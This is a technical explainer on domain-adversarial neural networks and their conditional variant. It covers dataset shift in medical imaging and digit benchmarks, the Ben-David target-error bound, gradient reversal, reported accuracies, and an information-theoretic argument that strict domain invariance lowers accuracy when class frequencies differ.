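# Domain-adversarial and conditional domain-adversarial training, and what strict invariance costs in accuracy

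## Domains, shifts and learned representations

Domain-adversarial training fits a neural network to data from multiple sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, so that its features reveal as little as possible about which source an example came from. A second network is trained to predict the source from those features, and the first learns features that make this prediction fail. The basic version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), removes traces of the source across the whole dataset. The conditional version (CDANN) removes them only within each class, for instance among healthy patients and, separately, among sick ones.

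Researchers developed these methods because a model that relies on features specific to one data source tends to fail on data from another. But some features that identify the source are also needed for prediction, so removing them lowers accuracy.

### One classifier, two hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and from the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The images labeled "pneumonia" made up 34.2% of the Mount Sinai data and 1.2% of the NIH data.

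Each hospital is a domain, meaning a probability distribution over pairs of an input X (the image) and a label Y (pneumonia or not). Some papers call a domain an "environment", and E stands for the domain of a given example. The models discussed here have two parts. The encoder turns X into a shorter list of numbers, the representation Z, and the classifier predicts Y from Z alone. The network that Zech and colleagues used passes a 224 by 224 pixel image through many layers, which reduce it to a handful of features just before the output.

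AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). A network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The higher combined score came largely from recognizing the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the image, gave 0.861, and a separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from each.

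To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues drew cohorts that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third system, in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia images, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much larger than chance would explain.

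The options for dealing with this depend on the available data. Wilson and Cook (2020), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, distinguish two settings. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has labelled images from one hospital (the source domain) and unlabelled images from the hospital where the model must work (the target domain). In domain generalization, the developer has labelled images from several hospitals but no images from the target, as when a company sells a model to a hospital it has never dealt with. Ordinary training on the pooled labelled data, ignoring domains, is called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

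### Three ways for hospitals to differ

A simplified example shows what can change between domains. Each X-ray either shows a shadow on the lung or does not. At Hospital A, half the patients are sick, and a shadow appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The obvious classifier, which calls a patient sick when there is a shadow, is wrong for 20% of patients. In each case below, Hospital B differs from Hospital A in only one respect.

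Under covariate shift, the distribution of the input X changes, but P(Y|X), the probability of the label given the input, stays the same. For example, B may also screen people without symptoms, so shadows are rarer there.

| Covariate shift | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| P(shadow) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| P(sick given shadow) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(sick given no shadow) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The classifier from A is still wrong for 20% of patients at B, but the share of patients who are sick falls from 0.50 to 0.32, and the share of sick patients who show a shadow falls from 0.80 to 0.50. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that covariate shift always changes P(Y), P(X|Y), or both.

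Under label shift the class frequencies P(Y) change while P(X|Y), the appearance of each class, stays fixed.

| Label shift | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| P(sick) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| P(shadow given sick) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(shadow given healthy) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(sick given shadow) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The disease looks the same in both places, but a shadow that meant an 80% chance of pneumonia at A means a 50% chance at B. The correction is simple if the class frequencies are known. In *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, Lemberger and Panico (2020) multiply each class probability by the class's target frequency divided by its source frequency, then rescale the results to sum to one. For a patient with a shadow, "sick" gets 0.80 × 0.20/0.50 = 0.32 and "healthy" gets 0.20 × 0.80/0.50 = 0.32, so each rescales to 0.50. When the target frequencies are unknown, Lemberger and Panico estimate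 them from unlabelled target data by repeating this calculation until the estimates stop changing.

Under conditional shift P(X|Y) itself changes. Suppose B has a worse scanner, which misses some shadows and produces others that are not there.

| Conditional shift | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| P(sick) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(shadow given sick) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| P(shadow given healthy) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
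| P(shadow) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The classifier's error doubles to 40%. Nobody could detect this from unlabelled images, because shadows are exactly as common at B as at A.

The vocabulary is unsettled, as Lemberger and Panico complain. They call label shift "prior shift" and use "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X). In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) call it prevalence shift when the disease becomes rarer, manifestation shift when it looks different in the body, and acquisition shift when the scanner or protocol changes. They also warn that domain adaptation can fail or do harm when prevalence changes, and several of the later cases support this.

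Hospitals rarely differ in only one way. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, the most obvious difference between clinical sites is how common the disease is, which reflects how common its causes are. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory, and the Emory patients were also younger. Part of the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai came from labelling, because the label also covered cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) formalizes one such combination of differences, in which the disease rate changes at each age while the symptoms, given age and disease, stay the same.

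The condition "P(Y|X) stays fixed" is also hard to apply when the domains share few inputs, because it compares them at the same X. If a network can identify the hospital from almost any image, the two sets of images probably overlap very little. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that the usual definition fails where the inputs do not overlap. It instead pairs inputs from the two domains by optimal transport, which matches two distributions at the least total distance, and then compares the labels within each pair. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses the same replacement. The problem of non-overlapping inputs does not arise for the one-bit X-ray.

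### Measuring information

The later arguments need three quantities, all in bits. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

The entropy of a two-valued label is 1 bit when both values are equally likely and 0 when the value is certain. The pneumonia label has an entropy of 0.93 bits at Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, and 0.09 bits at the NIH, where nearly all cases are negative.

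Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. At Hospital A the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a shadow makes one label 80% likely and the other 20%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the shadow provides 0.28 bits of information about the disease. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

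Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are, by comparing each with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q equals H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where M is the average of the two distributions. It ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. The pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH average 17.7%, which gives an entropy of 0.67 bits. The entropies for the two hospitals are 0.93 and 0.09 bits, and subtracting their mean from 0.67 leaves a divergence of 0.16 bits. If both hospitals contribute the same number of patients, this is also the mutual information I(Y;E) between label and hospital.

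The conditional mutual information I(X;E|Y) is the information X provides about the domain once the label is known. In the label-shift table, with equally many patients from each hospital, the shadow provides 0.024 bits about the hospital, and none once the label is known. In the conditional-shift table, the shadow provides no information about the hospital on its own, but 0.035 bits once the label is known. DANN penalizes a quantity like I(X;E) and CDANN one like I(X;E|Y), both computed on Z in place of X, so they penalize different features.

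### A bound on the target error

When does low error at one hospital guarantee low error at another? The standard answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every classifier h in the set 𝓗 from which training chooses,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*

leaving aside a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow. The left side is the target error, the share of mistakes at the new hospital. The first term on the right is the source error, which the developer can measure.

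The second term contains a divergence between the two input distributions:

d(S, T) = 2 · sup |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in 𝓗

The divergence is twice the largest difference between hospitals in how often two classifiers disagree, taken over all pairs of classifiers. Computing it requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that estimating a divergence of this kind amounts to training a classifier to tell the domains apart. If the best such classifier errs on a fraction *err* of a balanced sample, then d = 2(1 − 2·err), which ranges from 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing to 2 when it separates the domains perfectly.

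The third term, λ*, is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that any single classifier in 𝓗 can achieve. If no classifier works at both hospitals, λ* is large and we can't rely on anything learned at the source to work at the target.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that attains λ*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target data. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source data by at most ½d, and their disagreement rate on source data is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

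The shadow classifier shows how the terms of the bound behave. In the covariate-shift table, d is 2 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.6 and λ* is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the bound is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9, although the true target error is 0.2. In the conditional-shift table, d is 0 and λ* is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the bound is 0.2 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.8, while the true target error is 0.4. The bound is loose in both cases. The divergence is large under the covariate shift, which leaves the error unchanged, and zero under the conditional shift, which doubles it, so only λ* reflects the increase in error.

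On raw X-rays the bound is uninformative. A domain classifier that is right 99.9% of the time puts d close to 2, so the bound exceeds 1, and no error rate can be higher than that. But the inequality also holds for classifiers that work on Z, where the developer has some control because the encoder determines how far apart the domains lie. DANN and its relatives therefore train the encoder and classifier to make both the source error and the divergence between the domains' representations small.

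An early experiment supports the recipe. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a program to label words by grammatical function on financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original three million features, training loss was 0.003, the domain distance was 1.80 out of 2, and the target error was 25.3%. Projecting the features onto 200 random directions cut the distance to 0.22, but raised training loss to 0.254 and target error to 56.1%. A projection that grouped words by how they co-occur with words common to both domains kept both training loss (0.07) and distance (0.21) low. It had the lowest target error, 21.6%, a modest improvement over the original features. The random projection shows that a representation can bring domains together by destroying information.

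The recipe does not minimize λ*. Computing λ* requires target labels, which the developer lacks, and Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, add that it is usually intractable anyway. In their 2006 analysis, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ* was small for any reasonable representation. They knew that one could construct exceptions but believed that these would not arise in realistic problems. However, λ* on Z depends on the encoder. An encoder that maps images requiring different diagnoses to the same representation can raise λ* while lowering the divergence, and the training signal may not show the increase.

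An encoder trained to hide the domain, here the hospital, discards some scanner noise, but it may also discard information about the diagnosis. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) measures this loss in bits as I(X;Y|Z), the information that the image X still holds about the disease Y once the features Z are known. For a perfect encoder, this quantity is zero.

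## How DANN works: adapting a digit classifier to altered images

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with light strokes on a dark background. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) made a harder version, MNIST-M, by laying each digit over a patch from a color photograph and taking the absolute difference of the two images at each pixel. This inverts the photograph wherever the digit has a stroke. People can still read the digits easily, but a network trained only on MNIST classified 52% of them correctly, compared with 96% for a network trained on labelled MNIST-M images.

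DANN is meant to close that gap without any labels from MNIST-M, so MNIST is the source domain and MNIST-M the target. The task suits the method unusually well because every altered digit keeps its original label, which gives each class the same frequency in both domains, and because the background that separates the domains is unrelated to which digit an image shows.

### Three networks and one objective

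The encoder has parameters θ_f. From the representation Z, the classifier (θ_y) computes ten digit probabilities, and the discriminator (θ_d) computes the probability that the image came from MNIST-M. The classification loss L_y is the average of −log P(correct digit) over the labelled source images. The domain loss L_d is the average of −log P(correct domain) over batches of 128 images, half from each domain. (Ganin and colleagues add the averages for the two domains together, which only rescales λ below.) The objective combines the two losses:

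V(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

Here λ is the penalty weight, which has nothing to do with the λ* of the bound on the target error. Training looks for a saddle point, where the encoder and classifier minimize V while the discriminator maximizes it:

(θ̂_f, θ̂_y) = argmin V(θ_f, θ_y, θ̂_d)

θ̂_d = argmax V(θ̂_f, θ̂_y, θ_d)

L_d enters V with a minus sign, so maximizing V over θ_d makes the discriminator as accurate as possible. Minimizing V over θ_f favors features on which the discriminator does badly, while L_y preserves features that identify the digit.

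To approach such a point, each training step changes all three sets of parameters, with μ as the learning rate:

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

These are ordinary gradient descent steps except for the minus sign before λ in the first line. With a plus sign there, the encoder would learn features that make the domains easier to tell apart.

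Standard software minimizes a single loss and has no provision for flipping that sign. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. On the forward pass the layer leaves Z unchanged. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ:

R(z) = z, dR/dz = −λ I

where I is the identity matrix. No real function satisfies both equations, but the software only needs a rule for each direction. Ordinary gradient descent on L_y + L_d then carries out all three updates. The layer has no parameters to learn and fits into almost any network, which helps to explain why the method spread. After training, the developer discards the discriminator and keeps the encoder and classifier.

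At the start of training the discriminator's output is mostly noise, so λ starts at 0 and rises:

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

with p the fraction of training completed. The weight reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point, and ends very close to 1. Ganin and colleagues did not tune the constant 10. They applied the schedule only to the encoder's update, so that the discriminator learned at full speed from the beginning.

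### What the discriminator measures

Ganin and colleagues motivated the discriminator with a bound from Ben-David and colleagues, in which a domain classifier's error rate estimates the divergence between domains. A discriminator that minimizes cross-entropy estimates a slightly different quantity, which a short derivation gives exactly.

Let q(e|z) be the probability that the discriminator assigns to domain e when the representation is z, and P(e|z) the true probability. Measured in bits, the average loss at a given z splits into two parts:

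−Σ P(e|z) log₂ q(e|z) = H(E|Z=z) + KL(P(·|z) ‖ q(·|z))

The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when the discriminator outputs the true probabilities. Averaging over z therefore gives the lowest loss that any discriminator can reach:

min L_d = H(E|Z) = H(E) − I(E;Z)

H(E), the entropy of the domain label, depends only on how the batches mix the domains. It is 1 bit when half of each batch comes from MNIST and half from MNIST-M. So an encoder that raises the lowest loss the discriminator can reach reduces I(E;Z), the information the features carry about the domain, by the same amount. The same derivation covers any number of domains, which is how DANN extends to domain generalization.

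Suppose Z is a single on/off feature that is on for 90% of MNIST-M images and 10% of MNIST images. The best discriminator is right 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.47 bits, so the feature carries 0.53 bits about the domain. If the encoder changes the feature so that it is on for 60% of MNIST-M images and 40% of MNIST images, the information falls to 0.03 bits and the loss rises to 0.97 bits, just below the 1 bit that corresponds to complete invariance.

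When the two domains have equal weight, this information is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P_S and P_T, the distributions of Z in the source and target. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (Acuna, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) connects DANN to the same divergence, which belongs to a large family, and proves a bound on the target error for each member.

With an optimal discriminator, the encoder and classifier minimize L_y + λ I(E;Z), up to a constant. As λ grows, the second term outweighs any gain in classification, until only representations with I(E;Z) = 0 are acceptable. In this limit, DANN requires Z to be independent of E, so P_S(Z) must equal P_T(Z), and training minimizes the source loss among the representations that satisfy this constraint.

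The independence constraint does not depend on Y. If sevens and ones are equally common, an encoder that maps the target's sevens to the region of the source's ones and vice versa satisfies the constraint as well as a correct encoder does. L_y does not penalize this swap, since it is computed only on source images. Matching the feature distributions makes target accuracy equal to source accuracy if P(Y|Z) is the same in both domains. Ganin and Lempitsky expected this equality under covariate shift, but covariate shift only fixes P(Y|X), and the swap makes P(Y|Z) differ between domains. When the class frequencies differ between domains, even an encoder that maps every digit to the correct region violates independence.

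A small example in Ganin and colleagues' paper shows what information an encoder discards. The source is a set of points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and the target is the same points rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes but misclassified part of the target, and many of its hidden units roughly captured the angle of rotation. With the discriminator connected, the hidden units no longer captured the angle, and the network classified every point in both domains correctly.

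### Why training falls short of independence

A real discriminator rarely reaches the minimum loss in the derivation. Its loss equals H(E|Z) plus the average KL term, so 1 bit minus its loss is only a lower bound on I(E;Z). The encoder can raise the loss by removing domain information or by rearranging it into a form this discriminator cannot use.

Suppose Z consists of two binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both domains. The two features agree on every source image and disagree on every target image. Together they determine the domain, so I(E;Z) is 1 bit, yet a discriminator that only computes a weighted sum of the features does no better than guessing. Ganin and colleagues used this kind of discriminator, a logistic regression, in their shallow-network experiments. For MNIST they used a discriminator with one hidden layer of 100 units, and for the other image tasks they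 used one with two layers of 1,024 units. They described these choices as arbitrary.

Ganin and Lempitsky state that, in theory, the discriminator should be able to represent the disagreement between any two classifiers. They sketch a design that joins two copies of the classifier, but their experiments use plain layers. The discriminator also takes only one training step for each encoder step, so it always lags somewhat behind the encoder.

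The penalty weight is also finite. At λ = 1, one bit of domain information adds as much to the encoder's loss as one bit of classification loss. The encoder will therefore keep a feature that reveals 0.3 bits about the domain but lowers the classification loss by 0.5 bits.

Training can also stall. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey, points out that gradient reversal is vulnerable to vanishing gradients because it optimizes the true minimax objective. The gradient of L_d at the discriminator's output is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability it gives to the correct domain. When the domains are far apart and q is 0.99, this factor is only 0.01, so the encoder receives a tiny gradient just when the features most need to change. Training the encoder on swapped domain labels raises the factor to 0.99, but Ganin and Lempitsky tried this and saw no significant improvement.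 *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a later method, adversarial discriminative domain adaptation, which splits the objective in two and gives the encoder its own loss.

*Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, warns of the opposite problem: a single outlier can produce a gradient large enough to destabilize learning. The paper's fix is to cap the gradient from the discriminator.

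Without target labels, it is hard to tell whether any of this has gone wrong. For their shallow networks, Ganin and colleagues chose λ by "reverse validation". They trained a classifier on the labelled source and unlabelled target, used it to label the target, trained a second classifier in the opposite direction using those labels, and tested it against held-out source labels. A good score suggests that the target labels were correct but doesn't prove it, because an encoder that consistently swaps two classes could swap them back in the second step. This search would have taken too much computation for the deep networks, so they used the fixed schedule instead.

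### Accuracy on digits, signs and office objects

The image experiments used three targets besides MNIST-M. Two of these were SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB, which contains photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. Ganin and colleagues generated a synthetic source for each, using about 500,000 images of numbers in Windows fonts for SVHN and 100,000 artificial signs for GTSRB. The table gives the percentage of target images each network classified correctly. The last column shows the gain Ganin and Lempitsky had reported a year earlier for the same pair.

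| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target labels | Gain from DANN | Gain in the 2014 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 19.0 | 11.9 |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 | 9.7 | 14.7 |

DANN improved accuracy in every row of both papers' results. The sizes of the gains are less certain, since for two of the four pairs they differed by five to seven points between the papers, even though both describe nearly the same procedure. On MNIST-M, DANN recovered somewhat more than half of the accuracy the source-only network had lost.

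DANN did no better than the source-only network when adapting from MNIST to SVHN. The source-only network classified about 25% of the house numbers correctly, where guessing would give roughly 10%. Ganin and colleagues link this result to the features the networks produce before adaptation. A network trained on SVHN, the more varied dataset, already mixes the two domains' features to a large extent, while one trained on MNIST keeps them well apart.

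The swap of sevens and ones suggests another reason, though nobody tested it in these experiments. The discriminator pushes target features toward source features without regard to class, so the outcome probably depends on where the target classes start. Half of the MNIST-M images start near the correct source cluster, but only a quarter of the SVHN images do, and moving the rest onto the nearest source cluster would leave them misclassified.

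Ganin and colleagues tested the method on the Office collection, which has pictures of 31 kinds of everyday object in three domains: Amazon product pictures, webcam pictures and DSLR pictures. Because even the largest domain has only 2,817 labelled images, they started from AlexNet, which had already been trained on a large general image collection. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, give figures for the stronger ResNet-50 and for all six directions of transfer between the domains.

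| Source → target | AlexNet, source only | AlexNet, DANN | ResNet-50, source only | ResNet-50, DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → Webcam | 64.2 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 82.0 |
| DSLR → Webcam | 96.1 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Webcam → DSLR | 97.8 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Amazon → DSLR | – | – | 68.9 | 79.7 |
| DSLR → Amazon | – | – | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| Webcam → Amazon | – | – | 60.7 | 67.4 |

With ResNet-50, DANN raises average accuracy from 76.1% to 82.2%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the four transfer directions that involve Amazon. The other two directions are between cameras that produce similar pictures, so the source-only network makes few errors there for DANN to correct.

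The effect was much smaller on text. Ganin and colleagues trained shallow networks to judge whether a product review was favorable, using reviews from four domains: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Average accuracy over the twelve pairs of domains rose from 76.1% without the discriminator to 76.3% with it, a difference that would hardly matter to a user. DANN was ahead on nine of the pairs, and a statistical test gave a probability of 0.87 that it was the better method.

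In the same experiment, an older technique that learns features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies improved accuracy far more than DANN did. The ordinary network averaged 80.3% on those features, even though they made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw data did. This is consistent with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, because an upper bound permits low error at a large distance, though Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to contradict the theory. The result shows that reducing the distance between domains is not the only way to improve target accuracy. Adding DANN on top of these features lowered the distance and raised the average to 81.3%.

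These results are all historical. *SPA++* (2025), an adaptation method, includes DANN in its comparisons as the most classic adversarial method. Acuna and colleagues had already improved on DANN considerably by changing only the adversarial part. They argue that DANN wrongly ignores the classifier's output, and replace the discriminator with a network of the same shape as the classifier, with one output per class. For each image, training uses only the output for the class that the classifier predicts. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.8% on Office, and from 57.6% to 66.8% on Office-Home, a larger collection of the same type.

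Both versions can be read as minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the choice of divergence cannot explain the difference between them. Different training settings may explain some of it. The DANN figures that Acuna and colleagues list for Office match those of Chen and colleagues to the decimal, so they evidently come from earlier runs, while the new method used settings from more recent work.

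### Better transfer, weaker separation of classes

DANN's gains in target accuracy do not show how the features changed. Chen and colleagues compared the features that DANN learned on Office with ResNet-50 to those of the source-only network. They distinguished transferability, which is how well the features bridge the gap between domains, from discriminability, which is how easily a classifier trained on those features with labels can separate the classes.

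Chen and colleagues measured discriminability in two ways. First, they used the ratio that linear discriminant analysis maximizes when it chooses a projection, which is the spread between the class averages relative to the scatter within each class. Second, they trained a small neural network on the fixed features and measured its error rate. By both measures, the DANN features separated the classes less well than the source-only features.

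This is compatible with DANN's higher target accuracy. The Office table reports the accuracy of a classifier trained only on source labels, which improves when the source and target features line up. The discriminability test also uses target labels, so it estimates how well any classifier could do on those features. DANN lowered this best achievable accuracy but brought the source-trained classifier closer to it. The best classifier's error corresponds closely to λ*, the term in the bound that cannot be measured in DANN training.

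To find the cause, Chen and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the features of each domain. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the feature space and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the features extend along it. They then measured the angle between directions of equal rank in the two domains. Only the directions with the largest singular values tended to line up, so these accounted for most of what transferred.

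The encoder suppresses the remaining directions because they differ between domains and so help a discriminator tell the domains apart. These directions also hold much of the detail that separates similar classes. In the DANN features, their singular values had shrunk relative to the largest one.

The remedy, batch spectral penalization (BSP), adds a term to the training loss:

L_BSP = Σ (σ²_{S,i} + σ²_{T,i}), over i = 1, …, k

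Here σ_{S,i} and σ_{T,i} are the i-th largest singular values of the source and target features in the current batch. Penalizing the k largest keeps a few directions from dominating, which makes the others relatively stronger. Adding BSP to DANN raised average accuracy on Office from 82.2% to 87.7%, and accuracy from Amazon to Webcam from 82.0% to 93.0%. CDAN, whose discriminator also receives the classifier's predicted class, gained less from BSP, perhaps because conditioning on the class had already protected some of the same detail. Its average rose from 86.6% to 88.5%.

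The improvement supports the explanation but does not prove it, because penalizing large singular values also restrains the network in ways unrelated to domains. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for One-stage Object Detector using Offsets to Bounding Box* (2022) provides independent support from detectors that adapt from clear street scenes to foggy ones. Aligning all the features left one singular value dominant and the rest much smaller, compared with a reference model. Aligning features according to their position relative to the object's bounding box avoided most of this effect.

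*Information-theoretic regularization for Multi-source Domain Adaptation* (2021) tests BSP with several source domains at once and finds that a constant penalty is unreliable. It sometimes made transfer worse when the domains were already close, as with the Webcam and DSLR pictures. A penalty that starts high and fades during training worked better, preserving varied features early on and leaving the discriminator more influence later.

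## Digits whose class frequencies differ between domains

On the Office pictures, DANN's features lost detail as a side effect of training, and an extra penalty made up for some of the loss. When class frequencies differ between domains, the conflict between invariance and accuracy is in the objective itself. The class is then evidence about the domain, so an encoder that removes all information about the domain must also remove some information about the class.

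Li, Murias and colleagues (2019), in *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, illustrate this with two digits. The source is MNIST with 90% zeros and 10% ones, and the target is MNIST-M with 10% zeros and 90% ones. If the representation Z identifies every digit, a discriminator that predicts "source" for zeros and "target" for ones is right for 90% of the images. DANN trains the encoder to reduce that accuracy to 50%, which no encoder can do while one classifier labels every digit correctly in both domains.

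### How much label information independence allows

The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to split the information that Z carries about the class Y and the domain E together:

I(Z; Y,E) = I(Z;E) + I(Z;Y|E) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;E|Y)

Rearranging gives an identity that holds for any representation:

I(Z;Y) = I(Z;Y|E) + I(Z;E) − I(Z;E|Y)

If Z is independent of E, the term I(Z;E) is zero. The term I(Z;E|Y) is never negative, so dropping it gives an upper limit:

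I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y|E) ≤ H(Y|E)

The last inequality holds because Z cannot remove more uncertainty about Y than remains once the domain is known.

If Z is independent of the domain E, it can carry at most H(Y|E) = H(Y) − I(Y;E) bits about the class Y. For the pneumonia label at Mount Sinai and the NIH, with equally many patients from each, the limit is 0.51 bits out of 0.67. In the two-digit example, with half the images from each domain, zeros and ones are equally common overall, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Within either domain the split is 90 to 10, so H(Y|E) is 0.469 bits. An independent Z therefore carries at most 0.469 bits about the digit, even though every image shows its digit clearly. If Z is not fully independent, the limit rises by the number of bits Z carries about the domain, so a Z that carries 0.1 bits about the domain can carry at most 0.569 bits about the digit.

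Independence also sets a lower bound on the sum of the two error rates. A classifier's predictions depend only on Z, so it labels the same share p of images "one" in both domains. Ones make up 10% of the source and 90% of the target, so at least |p − 0.1| of the source predictions and |0.9 − p| of the target predictions are wrong. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 0.8. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) prove the special case where the source error is zero, in which the target error is at least the difference in class frequency.

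An encoder can reach this floor with three values of Z:

| Value of Z | MNIST (source) | MNIST-M (target) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10% of images, all ones | 10% of images, all ones |
| b | 80% of images, all zeros | 80% of images, all ones |
| c | 10% of images, all zeros | 10% of images, all zeros |

Each value of Z is equally common in both domains, so Z is independent of E. A classifier trained on the source predicts "zero" for b and is always right on MNIST, but wrong on 80% of MNIST-M.

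Over the two domains together, a and c determine the digit, while b leaves both digits equally likely, so Z carries 0.2 bits about the digit. No representation independent of the domain can carry more, so the limit of 0.469 bits is correct but cannot be reached. For any value of Z, the uncertainty about the digit is the entropy of the average of the two domains' proportions of ones. Because entropy is concave, the average uncertainty is lowest when every proportion is 0 or 1. Since the proportions average 0.1 in the source and 0.9 in the target, the two domains' proportions must differ for at least 80% of the images, which leaves at least 0.8 bits of uncertainty.

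If the domain is known, though, this Z identifies every digit. A classifier trained on labelled MNIST-M images would make no errors on MNIST-M using the same three values of Z. But making Z independent of the domain has ruled out a single classifier that works in both domains.

### When only the frequencies differ

The three-valued code sends most MNIST zeros to b and all MNIST-M zeros to c, so the encoder has to detect the domain to make the code independent of it. It can do this because MNIST-M digits have photographic backgrounds. Under pure label shift, each class looks the same in both domains, so the encoder has no such cue and requiring independence reduces accuracy even more.

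Let π_S and π_T be the shares of positive examples in the source and target. P(X|Y) is the same in both domains and the encoder computes Z from X alone, so P(Z|Y) is also the same in both, for any encoder. The distributions of Z are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

P_S(Z) = π_S P(Z|Y=1) + (1 − π_S) P(Z|Y=0)

P_T(Z) = π_T P(Z|Y=1) + (1 − π_T) P(Z|Y=0)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

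P_S(Z) − P_T(Z) = (π_S − π_T) [P(Z|Y=1) − P(Z|Y=0)]

Independence makes the left side zero. Since π_S and π_T differ, the bracket must be zero, so Z has the same distribution for both classes and carries no information about Y.

Any classifier on such a Z labels a share p of the zeros as "one", and the same share of the ones. In a version of the two-digit example without the backgrounds, its error is 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p in the source and 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p in the target. These sum to 1 for every p, so over the two domains the classifier does no better than one that ignores the image. With other class frequencies, the sum depends on p, and its minimum is the smaller of π_S + π_T and 2 − π_S − π_T. In the hospital example of label shift, where half the patients at A and a fifth at B are sick, the best classifier on such a Z calls everyone healthy. Its error is 0.5 at A and 0.2 at B, while the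 classifier that uses the shadow has an error of 0.2 at both.

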